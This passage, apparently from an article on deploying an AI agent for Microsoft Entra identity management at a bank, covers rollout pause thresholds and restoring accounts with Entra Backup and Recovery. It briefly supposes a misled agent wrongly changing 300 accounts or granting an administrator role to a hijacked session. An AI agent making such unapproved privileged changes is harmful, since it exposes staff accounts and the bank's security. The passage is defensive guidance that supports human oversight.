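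### A rule for stepping back

Every stage of the test needs a numerical rule like the one Microsoft publishes for the phased rollout of new sign-in policies. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*, the rollout pauses if a policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase. The enabled policy then returns to report-only mode, and the administrator gets a report on why the sign-ins failed.

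Ten per cent is a generous limit. In a phase with 2,000 sign-ins, the policy could block 199 of them without triggering the pause, and all 199 might belong to the night staff of one warehouse. The figure also mixes legitimate users with attackers whom the policy was right to block. The bank could watch each group separately and pause by hand if the policy blocks a single administrator or more than 2% of any group. (The 2% is a suggestion as well.)

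### Restoring what an agent changed

Going back to an earlier version of the agent doesn't undo its changes to accounts. To undo them, the bank needs to know each account's previous state. Entra Backup and Recovery saves a copy of users, groups, applications and Conditional Access policies once a day. Microsoft says not even the most powerful administrator can delete or alter these copies, so an intruder or a misled agent can't destroy them either. Administrators can compare a backup with the current directory and choose what to restore.

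As of December 2026, the standard plan keeps backups for seven days and a premium plan, still in preview, keeps them for 30 (Microsoft also has a preview feature that prevents permanent deletion of critical objects for seven days after an ordinary deletion). Either period is long enough to recover from a mass lockout, which people notice the same day, but too short for a payroll officer who loses access to her tax application in November and finds out in April.

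Restoration has other limits, which Microsoft lists in its documentation:

- Recovering 500,000 changes can take up to 30 hours, and only one job can run at a time.
- The service can't bring back permanently deleted objects.
- It can't recover accounts that come from a company's own directory, which administrators have to repair there.
- It doesn't cover mailboxes, SharePoint sites or Azure resources.

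Restoring everything can also do new damage. If an account didn't exist when Entra made the backup, the recovery deletes it, though not permanently. Suppose an agent wrongly changes 300 accounts on Wednesday and the bank restores the whole directory to Monday's state. A clerk who joined on Tuesday loses her account, and Leah may get back the payroll access her manager had just removed. The bank should restore only the accounts the agent changed, so it needs a list of those changes with the old and new values.

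Before an agent changes real accounts, even with approval, the bank should rehearse undoing its changes. It could have the agent disable 50 test accounts and remove them from their groups, then time how long staff take to find and reverse every change. The rehearsal should include changes to role assignments, because Microsoft's summary of what the service backs up doesn't mention those assignments.

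Even a perfect restoration covers only the directory. If an agent made Karita a User Administrator for an hour while a thief had her session, the bank could remove the role in seconds, but it would then have to check every password reset from her account during that hour.
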